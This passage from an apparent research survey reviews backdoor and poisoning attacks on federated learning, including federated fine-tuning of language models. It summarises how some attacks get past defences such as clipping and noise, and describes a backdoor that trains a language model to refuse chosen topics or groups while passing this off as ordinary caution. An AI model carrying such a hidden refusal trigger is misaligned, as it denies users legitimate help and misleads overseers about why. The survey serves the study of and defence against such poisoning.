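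Many newer attacks require less of the attacker. *FTA* (2023) describes a backdoor whose trigger changes from image to image, so that the model has to change less to learn it. The attack got past eight defences, including clipping, and succeeded more than 98% of the time on handwritten characters. *DOPA* (2025) proposes a backdoor that a single client can plant, and tests it against clipping, noise and more elaborate defences. In *XFED* (2026), malicious clients do not need to coordinate. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) describes an attack on systems that add noise to protect privacy. Sun and colleagues had recommended a weaker form of this noise addition as a defence.

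Federated learning is now also used to fine-tune language models. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attacker who trains a model to refuse questions about chosen topics or groups of people, so that the refusals look like ordinary caution. In a federated test, the model refused more often as the share of malicious clients rose from 1% to 20%. With 10% malicious, it refused less than 10% of the targeted questions, whether the attacker corrupted data or updates. At 20%, the model also became less helpful and less safe in general, which might give the attack away. The attacker's share mattered in this test, whereas in Souly and colleagues' centralised experiments a fixed number of poisoned documents was enough.

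Clients can also poison a language model by accident. *FedDetox* (2026) considers users whose devices hold unsafe conversations, and training on these conversations may weaken the model's safety training. The experiments use a model with 1.5 billion parameters and ten clients, two of which take part in each round. The proposed defence filters the data on each device before training. This suits accidental poisoning, but an attacker who controls a device could turn the filter off.

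All the attacks described here took place in simulations, usually on public data divided among simulated clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that the data in real federated systems is private. They name systems in use at Google, Apple and the Chinese bank WeBank, but give no example of an attack on one. The lack of an example is weak evidence that no attack has happened. They also point out that an operator who has never seen the model perform at its best cannot tell that an attack has lowered its accuracy by a few points.
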